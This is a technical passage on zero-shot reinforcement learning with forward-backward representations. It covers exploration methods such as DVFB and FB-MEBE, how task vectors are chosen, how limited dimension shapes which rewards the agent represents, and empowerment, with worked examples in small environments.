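Training for all rewards accounts for only part of Meta Motivo's performance. The optimality theorem requires each policy to maximise $F^\top z$ alone, and the imitation term breaks this condition. Even with an exact representation, each policy would be a compromise between earning the reward and moving like the people in the recordings. This compromise helps when the best behaviour resembles human movement, as it does in most of the test tasks, such as crawling and raising the arms. It could reduce performance on rewards that call for unnatural movement.

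Like the reward prior Ollivier wanted, the recordings indicate which tasks the limited representation should serve, but they do so through examples of behaviour. Unlike imitation alone, zero-shot training lets the agent respond to a reward function that nobody attached to any recording and represent a sum of several rewards as a single new task vector. It is difficult to say how much of the score on the 45 tasks comes from the recordings and how much from zero-shot training, because agents without the recordings learn so little on this body.

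BFM-Zero, which Li and colleagues presented in 2026, applies the forward-backward approach to a real humanoid robot and also uses recorded human motion to steer training. The argument for steering is stronger on hardware, because a policy that maximises an arbitrary reward in simulation may rely on movements that the motors cannot perform or that would damage the robot. A family of policies that stays close to human movement may therefore be more useful than one trained equally for every reward.

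## What the agent does before it is given a reward

The optimality theorem for forward-backward representations applies to an agent that already has a task vector, so it does not determine what the agent does before then. In offline pretraining, the agent does not act. In online pretraining, it collects its own data, so it needs a rule for choosing its behaviour. A trained agent also needs one if it is running in its environment before anyone gives it a task.

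### Offline pretraining

An offline agent learns from transitions that another policy collected. The training loss uses the action that $\pi_z$ would take in each next state, but the agent never carries out that action. If the agent has learned one part of its environment much better than another, the first explanation to check is the algorithm that gathered the data. In the maze tests by Touati and colleagues, changing that algorithm more than doubled the score of the same forward-backward method.

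Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation*, separated the effect of the data from that of the loss. They trained two forward-backward agents on the walker. One learned offline from data that an RND agent had collected, and the other learned online from its own experience. After a million steps, they drew 20 random task vectors for the online agent and ran each policy four times. All 80 runs covered only short distances, while 80 runs of the RND agent were much more varied. Some of the offline agent's policies travelled far. The offline agent's walking score improved during training, while the online agent's stayed low.

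They also compared each agent's predicted values for recorded trajectories with the rewards those trajectories earned for walking. The offline agent predicted higher values for better walking, but the online agent predicted higher values for trajectories that earned little, presumably because its data contained too little good walking for it to learn accurate successor measures. The offline agent's training objective was no better than the online agent's, so its advantage came from RND's exploration.

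### Pursuing random rewards

The online agent in that comparison explored roughly as Touati and Ollivier had proposed, by following the policy for a random $z$. In their robot arm and Ms. Pacman experiments, the agent also took a random action 20% of the time. Every $z$ stands for some reward, so the agent spent each episode pursuing a reward that nobody had chosen. (Their maze results say nothing about this scheme, because the agent did not use it there.)

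With a perfect representation, this would explore the four-state environment well. If the data cover the states equally and $z$ has a random direction, each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Starting from H, the agent goes to that state and stays there. Over many episodes it spends 32.5% of its discounted time in H and 22.5% in each of A, B and D. Training for all rewards can therefore produce wide coverage without an exploration bonus, because different rewards send the agent to different states.

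During training, though, the representation is least accurate where the agent has not yet been. Suppose the data contain visits to H, A and B but not to D. Training has never corrected the forward function for the move to D, and $B(\mathrm{D})$ has not been trained on any visits to D. A random $z$ then mostly encodes preferences among H, A and B, and the agent goes to D only if an untrained prediction happens to be high or if it picks that move at random. With a 20% chance of a random action and four actions in H, the probability of picking it at random is 5% per step, which is enough to reach D in this example. If a new region lay behind three such moves in a row, the probability of making them all would be about 1 in 8,000.

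This can create a loop in which narrow data produce a representation that distinguishes few behaviours, random task vectors then select similar behaviours, and the data stay narrow. How bad this gets depends on the environment. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) found that following random task vectors worked far better than taking random actions in all five simulated domains, and they call it "a fairly good strategy" for easy tasks such as the cheetah's.

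### A separate value for exploration

Sun and colleagues point out that an obvious fix, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, cannot simply be added to the values the agent already learns. The product $F^\top z$ already estimates the return for a reward that $z$ completely determines. If training added the bonus to $F$, the forward function would no longer describe where the policy goes.

Their method, DVFB, learns the bonus in a separate value function $Q_P$. The intrinsic reward for $Q_P$ combines the RND bonus with a term from contrastive learning that favours varied and distinguishable transitions. The policy then maximises

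$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q_P(s,a,z),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of exploration.

Suppose the agent is in H, $z$ encodes a reward in A, and the agent has rarely visited D. If $F^\top z$ is 9 for going to A and 0 for going to D, while $\alpha Q_P$ is 1 for A and 12 for D, the agent goes to D even though it is nominally following the policy for A. This transition is added to the data used to train $F$ and $B$.

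The wide coverage comes from the added bonus, since the loss for $F$ and $B$ keeps its original form and the agent barely moved without the bonus. As with Meta Motivo's imitation term, the policies become compromises that the optimality theorem does not cover. The RND part of the bonus falls as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, so the distortion it causes should shrink.

Sun and colleagues report that DVFB had the best zero-shot scores among online unsupervised methods on all 12 of their simulated control tasks. After fine-tuning with real rewards, it was best on 10 of the 12.

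### Following the least certain policy

Armengol Urpí and colleagues leave the policies as they are and change how the agent chooses $z$. They train several forward networks $F_1,\dots,F_K$, each with its own target network, and use the disagreement among them to measure the agent's uncertainty. All of them share one backward function, which matters because the factorisation is not unique, so networks with different backward functions could learn different $F$ while predicting the same visits.

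For a task vector $z$, the disagreement about the return is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\big] = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\big(F_k(s,a,z)-\bar F(s,a,z)\big)^\top z\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar F$ is the average of the networks. The agent draws many random task vectors, computes the disagreement for each in its current state, and follows the policy with the highest one. It repeats the choice every 100 steps, ten times per episode.

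Suppose an agent in H has two networks and has visited A often but D only once. For a reward in A, both networks predict a return of 9, so the variance is 0. For a reward in D, one network correctly predicts 9, and the other predicts 3 because it has not yet learned that the agent can stay in D. The average is 6 and the variance is 9, so the agent pursues the reward in D and collects data that will resolve the disagreement. If both networks had wrongly predicted that the agent would spend no time in D, the variance would have been 0, and this rule would have given the agent no reason to go there.

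The experiments covered 15 tasks for the walker, cheetah, hopper, quadruped and a point mass in a maze, with ten random seeds. In every domain the new rule needed less experience than random task vectors to reach a given score, and its final scores were similar or better. The advantage was smallest on the cheetah. Choosing $z$ only once per episode made performance noticeably worse for the hopper and in the maze, and made little difference elsewhere.

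The exact measure of uncertainty may not matter much. A variant of the method used disagreement about the whole vector $F$ instead of the single number $F^\top z$. In one trained maze agent, the two measures were only weakly related across task vectors ($R^2 = 0.18$), yet exploring with either gave similar performance.

Coverage again depends on an added rule, since the forward-backward loss does not make the agent seek uncertainty. But this rule fits the aim of acting well for any reward better than a novelty bonus does, because the agent visits unfamiliar places only when they affect its predictions of return for some reward.

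### Seeking rare states on a quadruped robot

Random task vectors caused more problems on a four-legged robot. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a forward-backward agent online in a simulator of the Unitree Go2, which has 12 actuated joints. They did not have a large collection of motion recordings to guide training, as there had been for humanoids. With $z$ drawn uniformly, the data drifted towards low speeds, performance degraded during training, and the robot dragged its feet.

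Hu and colleagues first tried to fix the gait. They added a second value function, $Q_{\text{reg}}$, which penalises joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action and feet sliding on the ground, and trained the policy to maximise $F^\top z + \lambda_{\text{reg}} Q_{\text{reg}}$. The robot dragged its feet less, but it also explored even less. They suspect this is because a robot can avoid all three penalties by standing still.

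Their full method, FB-MEBE, keeps this term and changes the choice of $z$. It aims to maximise the entropy of the robot's past behaviour, which is highest when the behaviour is spread evenly over the possibilities. The procedure is as follows:

1. A density model, a normalizing flow, estimates how common each stored state is. Its estimate for state $s$ is $q(s)$.
2. The algorithm draws states from the stored data with weights $(q(s)+\epsilon)^{-\beta}$, where $\beta=2$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for stability.
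3. For each state drawn, it sets $z = B(s)$, the task vector for reaching that state.
4. The robot uses such vectors 80% of the time and uniformly random ones 20% of the time.

Suppose the data for the four-state environment consist of 60% H, 25% A, 10% B and 5% D. With $\beta=0$, the agent would choose targets in the same proportions. With $\beta=2$, and ignoring $\epsilon$, it chooses each target with probability proportional to $1/q$, so it targets D 56% of the time, B 28%, A 11% and H 5%. The agent most often targets the state it has visited least, among those it has visited at least once.

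Hu and colleagues tested FB-MEBE on 17 tasks of tracking a velocity and 17 of holding a body orientation, with five random seeds. On the velocity tasks, FB-MEBE had the highest average return, mostly because the other versions did badly at high speeds. Entropy and return both rose with $\beta$. On the orientation tasks, FB-MEBE's final return matched that of the best alternative, and the version with $\beta=0$ learned faster. FB-MEBE was better at large tilts but worse at small ones, which a robot experiences even without directed exploration. The trained policies also ran on a real Go2 without further training. The robot could, for example, walk forward while keeping its body pitched at 15 degrees.

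Hu and colleagues left the forward-backward objective unchanged, so the coverage comes from the rule for choosing $z$. The designers also chose what the rule should cover. For the velocity tasks, the density model received only the robot's forward and sideways speed, and the algorithm discarded states in which the body tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. Without this filter, a rule that favors rare velocities could also have favored falls, because a falling robot can move quickly. Even with such restrictions, the rule sometimes leads the robot to extreme states that no task needs.

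### After training, with no task yet

Suppose a trained agent has to act before anyone has given it a reward. A natural objective is the one from training, the expected return over all the rewards it might be given. A fixed policy's average return over many rewards equals its return on the average reward, so only the average reward in each state matters.

Under a prior that is symmetric around zero, such as Ollivier's white-noise prior, this average is zero in every state. From H, the policy "go to A and stay" has an expected return of $1\times0 + 9\times0 = 0$. Every other policy in the four-state environment, including "go to D and stay", also has an expected return of 0, so maximizing this objective does not favor any policy.

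The tie also occurs without negative rewards. Under Ollivier's goal-reaching prior, the average reward in every state is $\rho(s)\times 1/\rho(s) = 1$ for any data distribution $\rho$. Every policy spends a total of 10 units of discounted time across the states, so its expected return is 10.

Among priors, only one whose average reward differs between states would break the tie. If the average reward were 0.1 in A and 0 elsewhere, the agent in H should go to A. The variance penalty that Ollivier considers would also break the tie, in favour of policies that divide their time between several states.

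All this assumes that the agent never changes its policy. If it can switch policies once it is given the reward, the state it waits in matters, because from D it can no longer reach A. The expected return above does not include the benefit of waiting in a state from which the agent can reach many others.

### The task vector zero

A trained agent's behavior without a task therefore depends on details of the implementation. A reward of 0 everywhere gives the task vector $z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,B] = 0$, so the estimated value $F^\top z$ is 0 for every action. The 2021 method trains with a softened policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(F^\top z/200)$, which makes all actions equally likely when $z=0$. Touati and Ollivier describe $z=0$ as the uniform policy. Their rescaling of $z$ divides it by $\sqrt{1+\lVert z\rVert^2/d}$, which leaves 0 unchanged. At test time,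 their agent had a 2% chance of taking a random action and otherwise took the action with the highest value. With all values tied, that choice would depend on how the code breaks ties, for instance by taking the first action in the list.

In the four-state environment, the uniform policy favors D. Each time the agent is in H, it has a 25% chance of moving to D, which it can never leave. Starting from H, it spends an average of 5.5 of its 10 units of discounted time in D, and it eventually reaches D in every run. If a user then asks for a reward in A, the agent can't collect any.

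Later methods usually restrict task vectors to a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* calls standard practice. Rescaling the zero vector to length $\sqrt d$ means dividing zero by zero. Software often guards against this. PyTorch's usual function, for instance, divides by the vector's length or a tiny constant, whichever is larger, so a zero vector stays zero. The policy network then receives an input that never occurred in training, and its output could be anything. With continuous actions, the network produces one particular movement, perhaps with noise added, so even the uniform policy is no longer the natural default.

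Normalising $z$ also prevents the agent from being nearly indifferent when rewards are small. In the 2021 method, a reward of 0.001 in A gives a tiny $z$ and a nearly uniform softened policy. With $z$ normalised to the sphere, that reward gives the same $z$, and so the same policy, as a reward of 1. If the only nonzero rewards are measurement errors, the agent therefore optimises for them.

At $z=0$, $F^\top z$ is 0, so a policy trained there would maximise only the term added in online training. For the quadruped, that term is $Q_{\text{reg}}$, which favours standing still, and for DVFB it is the exploration value, which favours unfamiliar states. But the quadruped's policy was not trained at $z=0$, because its task vectors come from the sphere or from normalised goals. A designer who wants the robot to wait quietly would do better to give it a reward for standing.

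### Finding out the reward by acting

In the usual zero-shot test, someone gives the agent the reward function or a set of stored states labelled with rewards. The Go2 agent, for example, received 100,000 labelled samples per task. This is not possible if the reward comes from a person's reactions or anything else the agent can observe only by acting. For this case, Touati and Ollivier proposed running the exploration policy again for some time and then averaging the observed rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* argues that a generic exploration policy may take very long to find the reward, and that it also explores differences the agent cannot act on. If the features describe position but not speed, trying different speeds wastes time.

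The proposed method, USF-UCB, keeps the pretrained policies fixed and uses them to explore. It treats each task vector as an option to try, as in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. After $t$ steps, the estimate of the weights is

$$\hat z_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\varphi(s_k)\,r_k,\qquad V_t = \lambda\,\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\varphi(s_k)\varphi(s_k)^\top .$$

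The matrix $V_t$ records which features the agent has already observed. At each step, the agent picks the task vector that maximises

$$\psi(s_t,z)^\top\hat z_t + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)} ,$$

where $\psi(s_t,z)$ contains the successor features of $\pi_z$ from the current state. The first term is the return that the agent expects from $\pi_z$ on its current estimate of the reward. The second is larger for policies that lead to features it has seldom observed, and $\beta_t$ sets how much this counts.

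In the four-state environment with one feature per state, $V_t$ counts visits. Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose the agent is in H after observing H eight times, A and B three times each, and D never. If all the observed rewards were 0, the first term is 0 for every policy. The second term, before it is multiplied by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, is 3.3 for staying in H, 4.5 for going to A and 9.0 for going to D, so the agent goes to D.

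If the agent had observed a reward of 1 on each visit to A, its estimate for A would be 0.75 and its expected return from going there would be 6.75. A would then score higher than D with $\sqrt{\beta_t}=1$ (11.3 to 9.0), but D would score higher with $\sqrt{\beta_t}=2$ (18.0 to 15.8).

So an agent that has to find its own reward has a reason to prefer some policies to others before it has seen any reward, because it can use what it learns now to get more reward later. However, the bonus measures only how much the agent would learn from a policy, not whether it could go back afterwards, so in this environment the method can send the agent into D permanently.

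The evidence so far is a proof of concept on a 9-by-9 grid, where the agent can move in all four directions and there is no such trap. Maximising over $z$ by gradient ascent was unstable, so in the experiments the agent used the best of several random task vectors. The paper also bounds the regret (the total value lost by not following the optimal policy at each step) by twice the sum of the exploration bonuses of the chosen policies. It does not prove that this sum grows slowly, so the bound does not yet show that the agent learns efficiently.

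The linearity assumption matters more here than in the offline setting. When the features cannot express the reward exactly, the regression result depends on which states are in the sample. An online agent chooses those states itself, so its early estimates of the reward can influence its later ones.

### Meta-reinforcement learning with zero-shot agents

Meta-reinforcement learning had already studied agents that discover the task by acting. These agents train on many environments and reward functions so that, in a new task, they can work out within a few attempts what is rewarded and then exploit it. Designers have to supply enough different reward functions for this training. A zero-shot agent trains without rewards, but it normally needs a large labelled dataset afterwards. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*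 that inferring $z$ online makes the two approaches direct competitors. They use OptiBFM, an earlier method by Rupf and colleagues that updates the agent's belief about $z$ between steps or episodes.

The test environment, ColorGrid, is a square grid of up to 9 by 9 cells. Each cell has its own reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. The layout can also change, so any two cells may be neighbours. The agents trained offline on data from a random policy and then had six episodes to adapt to a new task.

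With a single layout, the zero-shot agents adapted to rewards they had never seen, although they were still improving when the six episodes ended. The meta-learning agent needed many training rewards to adapt to unseen ones, but it did better on rewards like those from training. With several layouts, the zero-shot agents failed. A policy that receives only the state and $z$ cannot tell which layout it is in, so it learns a compromise between them.

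Grigsby and colleagues therefore add a network that reads the history of states and actions and summarises the dynamics of the current environment. It learns by predicting which action led from one state to the next and the representation of the next state. The zero-shot agent treats the summary as part of the state. On a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity, adding the summary recovered much of the lost accuracy. The table gives the average error in joint positions, so lower is better.

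| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| One setting of wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with the summary network | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Grigsby and colleagues describe the same collapse onto narrow behaviour that Sun and colleagues found in zero-shot agents that train online. Their method, MetaBFM, starts from DVFB's sum of two values but changes the exploration bonus. An RND bonus fades over training, so little of it remains when the agent meets a new task. MetaBFM's bonus resets at the start of each task and rewards states that are new within that task's few episodes, as well as transitions that reveal something about the dynamics. The agent also trains with varying values of the weight $\alpha$, which it receives as an input, so the designer can make the trained agent explore first and exploit what it has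 found later by changing $\alpha$.

MetaBFM also departs from the zero-shot setting during training, because it trains on some labelled rewards alongside its reward-free objective. Grigsby and colleagues report that it matches supervised meta-learning on rewards like those it trained with and adapts to rewards outside that set.

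## Which rewards and states the training represents best

Exploration determines which states enter the data. The training loss, the dimension $d$ and the task vectors the agent trains on then determine what it learns about those states. None of this would affect the final policies if the representation were exact, but with a limited $d$ the agent performs better on some rewards than on others.

### How the data weight the errors

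The forward-backward loss is an average over the data, and the data enter it twice. Touati and colleagues write the size of an error $E$ in the predicted discounted time as

$$\lVert E\rVert_\rho^2 = \sum_{s,a,s'} \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s')}\,E(s,a,s')^2.$$

Errors therefore count more when the agent starts from a state that is common in the data, and less when they concern the time spent in a common state. Suppose the data for the four-state environment are 60% H, 25% A, 10% B and 5% D, ignoring the split between actions. A one-unit error in the predicted time spent in D, starting from H, has weight 0.6/0.05 = 12. The same error in the predicted time spent in H, starting from B, has weight 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

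Fitting a reward to the features weights errors differently from the training loss, because a poor fit at a rare state such as D adds little to the total error. So the training loss can put a lot of weight on predicting trips to a rare state, while the task vector still loses the reward there.

There is no guarantee for states that are missing from the data. Touati and Ollivier note that an exact representation requires the data to cover every state the policies can reach. If D is missing, no density relative to the data can describe a policy that goes there, so the optimality theorem does not apply. A reward in D also contributes nothing to the average that defines the task vector.

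The data may also affect how the agent uses its capacity. The quadruped robot did worse at small tilts when its exploration favoured rare orientations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent spent more of its capacity on extreme orientations, but it also collected a smaller share of its data near the upright position, which could also explain the result.

### Which rewards survive a small dimension

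For a single fixed policy, Touati and Ollivier show that the best model with $d$ dimensions is the singular value decomposition of the successor measure density, cut off after the $d$ largest patterns. For example, if an agent steps left or right with equal probability around a ring of 12 cells, the patterns are waves around the ring. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wave that repeats $k$ times has singular value $1/(1-0.9\cos(2\pi k/12))$. Waves that repeat 1 to 5 times each need two dimensions, a sine and a cosine.

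With $d=3$, the model keeps the constant and the first wave. Increasing $d$ to 5 adds the second wave, and increasing it to 7 adds the third. The table shows how much of a reward's variation around its mean these features can express.

| Reward | $d=3$ | $d=5$ | $d=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the position on the ring | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in six neighbouring cells, 0 elsewhere | 83% | 83% | 94% |
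| 1 in a single cell, 0 elsewhere | 18% | 36% | 55% |
| Alternately 1 and −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The alternating reward is uncorrelated with every feature in the table, so its task vector is zero. An agent could get a return of 10 by staying in a good cell, but this agent estimates a value of 0 for every action, so it might stay in a bad cell and get −10.

With $d=3$, the reconstruction blurs the reward for a single goal, giving 0.25 at the goal and 0.23 in the cells next to it. For an agent next to the goal, moving onto it is worth 2.48 and staying put is worth 2.28, compared with 9 and 0 under the true reward. The agent still prefers the goal if its estimates are exact, but an error of 8% is enough to stop it one cell short.

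This matches the grid maze, where Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped beside its goal at $d=25$. In the maze, they scored each policy by its true return as a fraction of the best possible return, averaged over all starting states. In their other three environments, the agent succeeded if it came within a set distance of the goal, so it could stop slightly short and still succeed.

Losing some features doesn't always hurt performance. Touati and colleagues measured how many independent directions the learned features used by counting the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ above $10^{-4}$. Features trained to predict the next state used only 15% of the available directions in both the maze and the quadruped environment. Yet these features failed only in the maze, and on the quadruped they beat the forward-backward agent. Features from forward-backward training used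 all their directions in all four environments.

### How far the preference for smooth rewards extends

Touati and Ollivier expect the same preference from forward-backward training in general, and they argue that it is useful even for rewards the features cannot express. The loss in return depends on the discounted sum, along the agent's path, of the part of the reward that the features miss. If that part alternates between 1 and −1 from cell to cell, it mostly cancels out for an agent that keeps moving around the ring, which collects $1 - 0.9 + 0.81 - \dots = 0.53$. An agent that stays in one cell collects 10 or −10 because the sign never changes.

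They state that they have no rigorous result here. The decomposition above holds for one policy at a time, but $B$ must work for all policies, and the optimal policy for the user's reward does not appear in the loss.

We can check how much this matters on the ring, using the 12 policies that each take the shortest route to one cell and stay there. The best shared features for a fixed set of policies come from decomposing all their successor measures together, and the ring's symmetry again makes these features waves. The table compares the sizes of the waves, measured as the root mean square over the 12 policies and ignoring the choice of first action.

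| Waves around the ring | Random wandering | Going to a cell and staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7.2 |

The smoothest waves still come first, but the differences beyond the first wave are very small. Three dimensions capture 93% of the squared size of the successor measure for random wandering, compared with 34% for the goal-reaching policies. An agent that stops somewhere spends most of its time at one point, and describing a point takes waves of every length.

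The preference for smooth rewards follows mathematically for a single policy that wanders, and one maze experiment is consistent with it. It remains a conjecture for the policies that a forward-backward agent learns, and the preference is probably weaker when many of those policies reach a place and stay there.

### Which tasks the agent practises

The loss also averages over task vectors $z$. When the networks have limited capacity, the distribution of $z$ determines which policies they learn well. If the representation were exact, any distribution that covers all directions would suffice.

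The first forward-backward agents drew the task vector $z$ from a rescaled Gaussian, which treats all directions alike. Touati and colleagues later drew half of the task vectors uniformly from a sphere. They set the other half to $B(s)$, the task vector for reaching a state $s$ picked at random from the stored data. This shifts training towards reaching goals, especially common states, because a state that makes up 60% of the data also makes up 60% of the goals. Hu and colleagues used goals for a larger share of the task vectors and favoured rare states.

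It is unclear how much these details matter. Hu and colleagues also trained a version that explored with rare goals but practised on goals drawn evenly from the stored data, and found no significant difference in returns on the velocity tasks. In that experiment, the gain came mainly from the data collected while pursuing rare goals.

A user's reward may also give a $z$ unlike any from training, and $F$ is unreliable for such a $z$. Touati and Ollivier suggest using generalised policy improvement over a set of more familiar task vectors, which limits the agent to combining policies it has practised. They did not need this method in their experiments.

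### Tasks drawn from recorded behaviour

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* replaces the random task vectors with ones extracted from the dataset. The argument starts from the feature occupancy $\psi^\pi$, which is the successor features of policy $\pi$ averaged over the starting states, so the return of $\pi$ for task vector $z$ is $z^\top\psi^\pi$. If $z$ is uniform on the unit sphere, the variance of this return across policies, averaged over $z$, is

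$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of $\psi^\pi$ across policies. If the policies differ in only two directions, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the result is 1 at $d=5$ and 0.1 at $d=50$. The paper calls this signal dilution. As $d$ grows, a random task distinguishes less and less between good and bad policies, provided the environment offers only limited variety and the $\lambda_i$ therefore shrink towards zero.

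Part of this effect is only a change of scale. The features in these experiments have unit length, so the mean square of the reward $\varphi(s)^\top z$ also falls as $1/d$, and multiplying all rewards by $\sqrt d$ would cancel the decline. The proposition alone doesn't show that learning must become harder. A stronger argument is that the agent can move its feature occupancy in only a few directions, and most random task vectors point in other directions.

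The method changes only the policy training:

1. It trains the features as usual and freezes them.
2. It cuts about 10,000 pieces of random length out of the recorded trajectories.
3. For each piece, it computes the discounted sum of the features and scales it to length 1. The result is the task vector that gives that piece of behaviour the highest reward.
4. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors and draws all practice tasks from the mixture.

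Suppose a recording in the four-state environment starts in H, moves to A and stays there for one more step. With one feature per state, the discounted sum is 1 for H and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for A, which gives the task vector (0.50, 0.86, 0, 0) after scaling. The best policy for this task goes to A and stays. The recording does not have to be optimal for the task extracted from it. But if D never appears in the data, no extracted task rewards going there. Extracted tasks also never penalise a state, although users may want to forbid some. Features with negative values would loosen this second restriction.

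The experiments used three simulated bodies, several kinds of features and five random seeds. Sampling from recorded behaviour gave better returns in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar returns in the other two. The average improvement was 20%. The next table compares ways of choosing the practice tasks.

| Practice tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 464 | 560 | 634 |
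| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories probably do badly because they mix several behaviours, including falls from which the quadruped rarely recovers. The quadruped's gain from 634 to 704 is smaller than the variation in the uniform result (±124).

Changing the dimension $d$ had a larger effect. With uniformly random tasks, returns fell sharply beyond 100 dimensions, and the cheetah and walker agents almost failed at 750 and 1,000. With tasks drawn from the data, returns stayed fairly stable up to 1,000, but performance mostly declined as more uniformly random tasks were mixed back in. A larger $d$ lets the agent represent more rewards in principle, but uniformly random tasks spread the training too thinly for the agent to use them.

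All of this evidence comes from tasks such as walking, running and jumping, which resemble what the recorded agents did. According to the paper, the method may underrepresent behaviours that are possible but rare in the data. The paper reports no tests on rewards for such behaviours, where random practice would probably lose by less, or even win.

### Leaving variables out on purpose

A designer can also narrow the family of rewards by training $B$ on only some state variables, as Touati and Ollivier did in Ms. Pacman. On the Go2 robot, $B$ received 10 of the 34 numbers that $F$ received: the body's height, its linear and angular velocity, and the direction of gravity relative to it. The other 24 were joint positions and speeds. A user could ask for a speed, a tilt and a height together, with a reward that fell off within a few centimetres of the target height. But no task vector could express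 a penalty for joint acceleration or sliding feet, since neither is a function of those 10 numbers. Hu and colleagues trained a separate value function for these penalties, so the user cannot change them after training.

### Reachable states, traps and uncontrollable variables

These mechanisms only partly favour states the agent can control. Touati and Ollivier prove that, for a fixed policy, the trained $B(s')$ is a weighted average of the forward vectors of the states from which the policy reaches $s'$, up to a linear transformation. States that the policy reaches from the same places therefore get similar backward vectors, even if they look different. In their continuous maze, the learned vectors separated positions on opposite sides of a wall and grouped positions on the same side, so distance in the representation reflected how the agent can move rather than straight-line distance.

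A low-rank successor measure gives priority to states where the agent spends much of its time, whether or not it has any control there. In the four-state environment with equal data coverage, suppose the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random and $d=1$. The best single feature then has 93% of its squared weight on D, the one state where the agent has no choice, because an agent that enters D stays there. For the four policies that each head for one state and stay there if they can, the figure is over 99%. The feature is still useful, since entering D is the most consequential choice available in H.

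A variable that the agent cannot influence can also take up capacity. Suppose a lamp beside the ring of 12 cells switches on or off with a probability of 1% at each step, whatever the agent does. For random wandering, the lamp's pattern has size $1/(1-0.9\times0.98) = 8.5$, compared with 4.5 for the first wave of the agent's position. With $d=2$, the features would describe only the constant and the lamp, not the agent's position. With $d=6$, they would add the first wave and a copy of it that changes sign with the lamp. Without the lamp, five dimensions would cover two waves. For the goal-reaching policies, the lamp's pattern is still slightly larger than the first wave, at 8.5 to 8.4. A variable has to change slowly to have this effect. If the lamp were instead set on or off at random at every step, its size would be only 1.

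A reward that depends only on the lamp cannot affect any decision, so the dimension that represents it is wasted unless a user wants the agent to behave differently when the lamp is on. Ollivier's criterion for the best features near a reference policy would leave the lamp out, because a reward for the lamp gives no action an advantage. The lamp example is a calculation for fixed policies, and the experiments described above do not isolate such a variable, so any claim about how much capacity it takes up in a trained agent is an inference. Hu and colleagues leave open whether forward-backward training implicitly gives priority to some behaviours.

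There are two ways to avoid the waste. If the designer knows which variable is irrelevant, it is enough to leave it out of $B$. Touati and Ollivier's more general version of their theorem needs no such knowledge. It models the successor measure density as

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') + \bar m(s,z,s'),$$

where the second term does not depend on the action and can have any rank. It does not affect the choice between actions, so the agent can ignore it when it acts. The lamp's own future is the same after every action, so $\bar m$ can absorb it, and the $d$ dimensions are left for the differences that the agent's actions make. The algorithm they trained uses $F^\top B$ alone.

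## Whether training for all rewards favours states with many options

In the four-state environment, the agent can reach every state from H but cannot leave D. With a single feature and equal data coverage, the best low-rank model puts most of its weight on D, so a limited representation does not automatically favour states with many options, like H. Training for all rewards could still favour such states through the set of policies it produces or through what each policy does. Several recent results bear on this, and most of them measure an agent's options by its empowerment.

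### Potential and effective empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Suppose the agent picks one of several policies and an observer later sees only the agent's state. Empowerment is the mutual information between the policy and that state, which is the number of bits the observer learns about the agent's choice.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish two versions of this quantity. Potential empowerment is the most that a state allows:

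$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max\, I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s),$$

where $Z$ is the chosen policy, $S_+$ is the state at a random later time set by the discount factor, and the maximum covers all sets of policies and all ways of choosing among them. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information for one given set of policies, with $Z$ drawn uniformly. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails start there. A set of policies that takes a different trail for each value of $Z$ has high effective empowerment.

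If moves always succeed and the agent is observed after exactly $n$ steps, with no discounting, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. From H the agent can reach four states in one step, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. From D it can reach only D, which gives 0 bits. A and B have 1 bit each, because the agent can only stay or return to H.

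Over two steps, A and B also have 2 bits of empowerment, since the agent can go through H to anywhere. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, point out that over long horizons empowerment becomes almost the same everywhere in a well-connected environment. They sum empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight, and use the result as a reward to pretrain a single policy that can be fine-tuned for a later task.

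Ji and colleagues' discounted version also keeps some of the difference between the states. With a discount factor of 0.9, potential empowerment is 1.63 bits in H, 1.42 in A and B, and 0 in D. The values are below 2 bits partly because the agent may be observed before it has moved.

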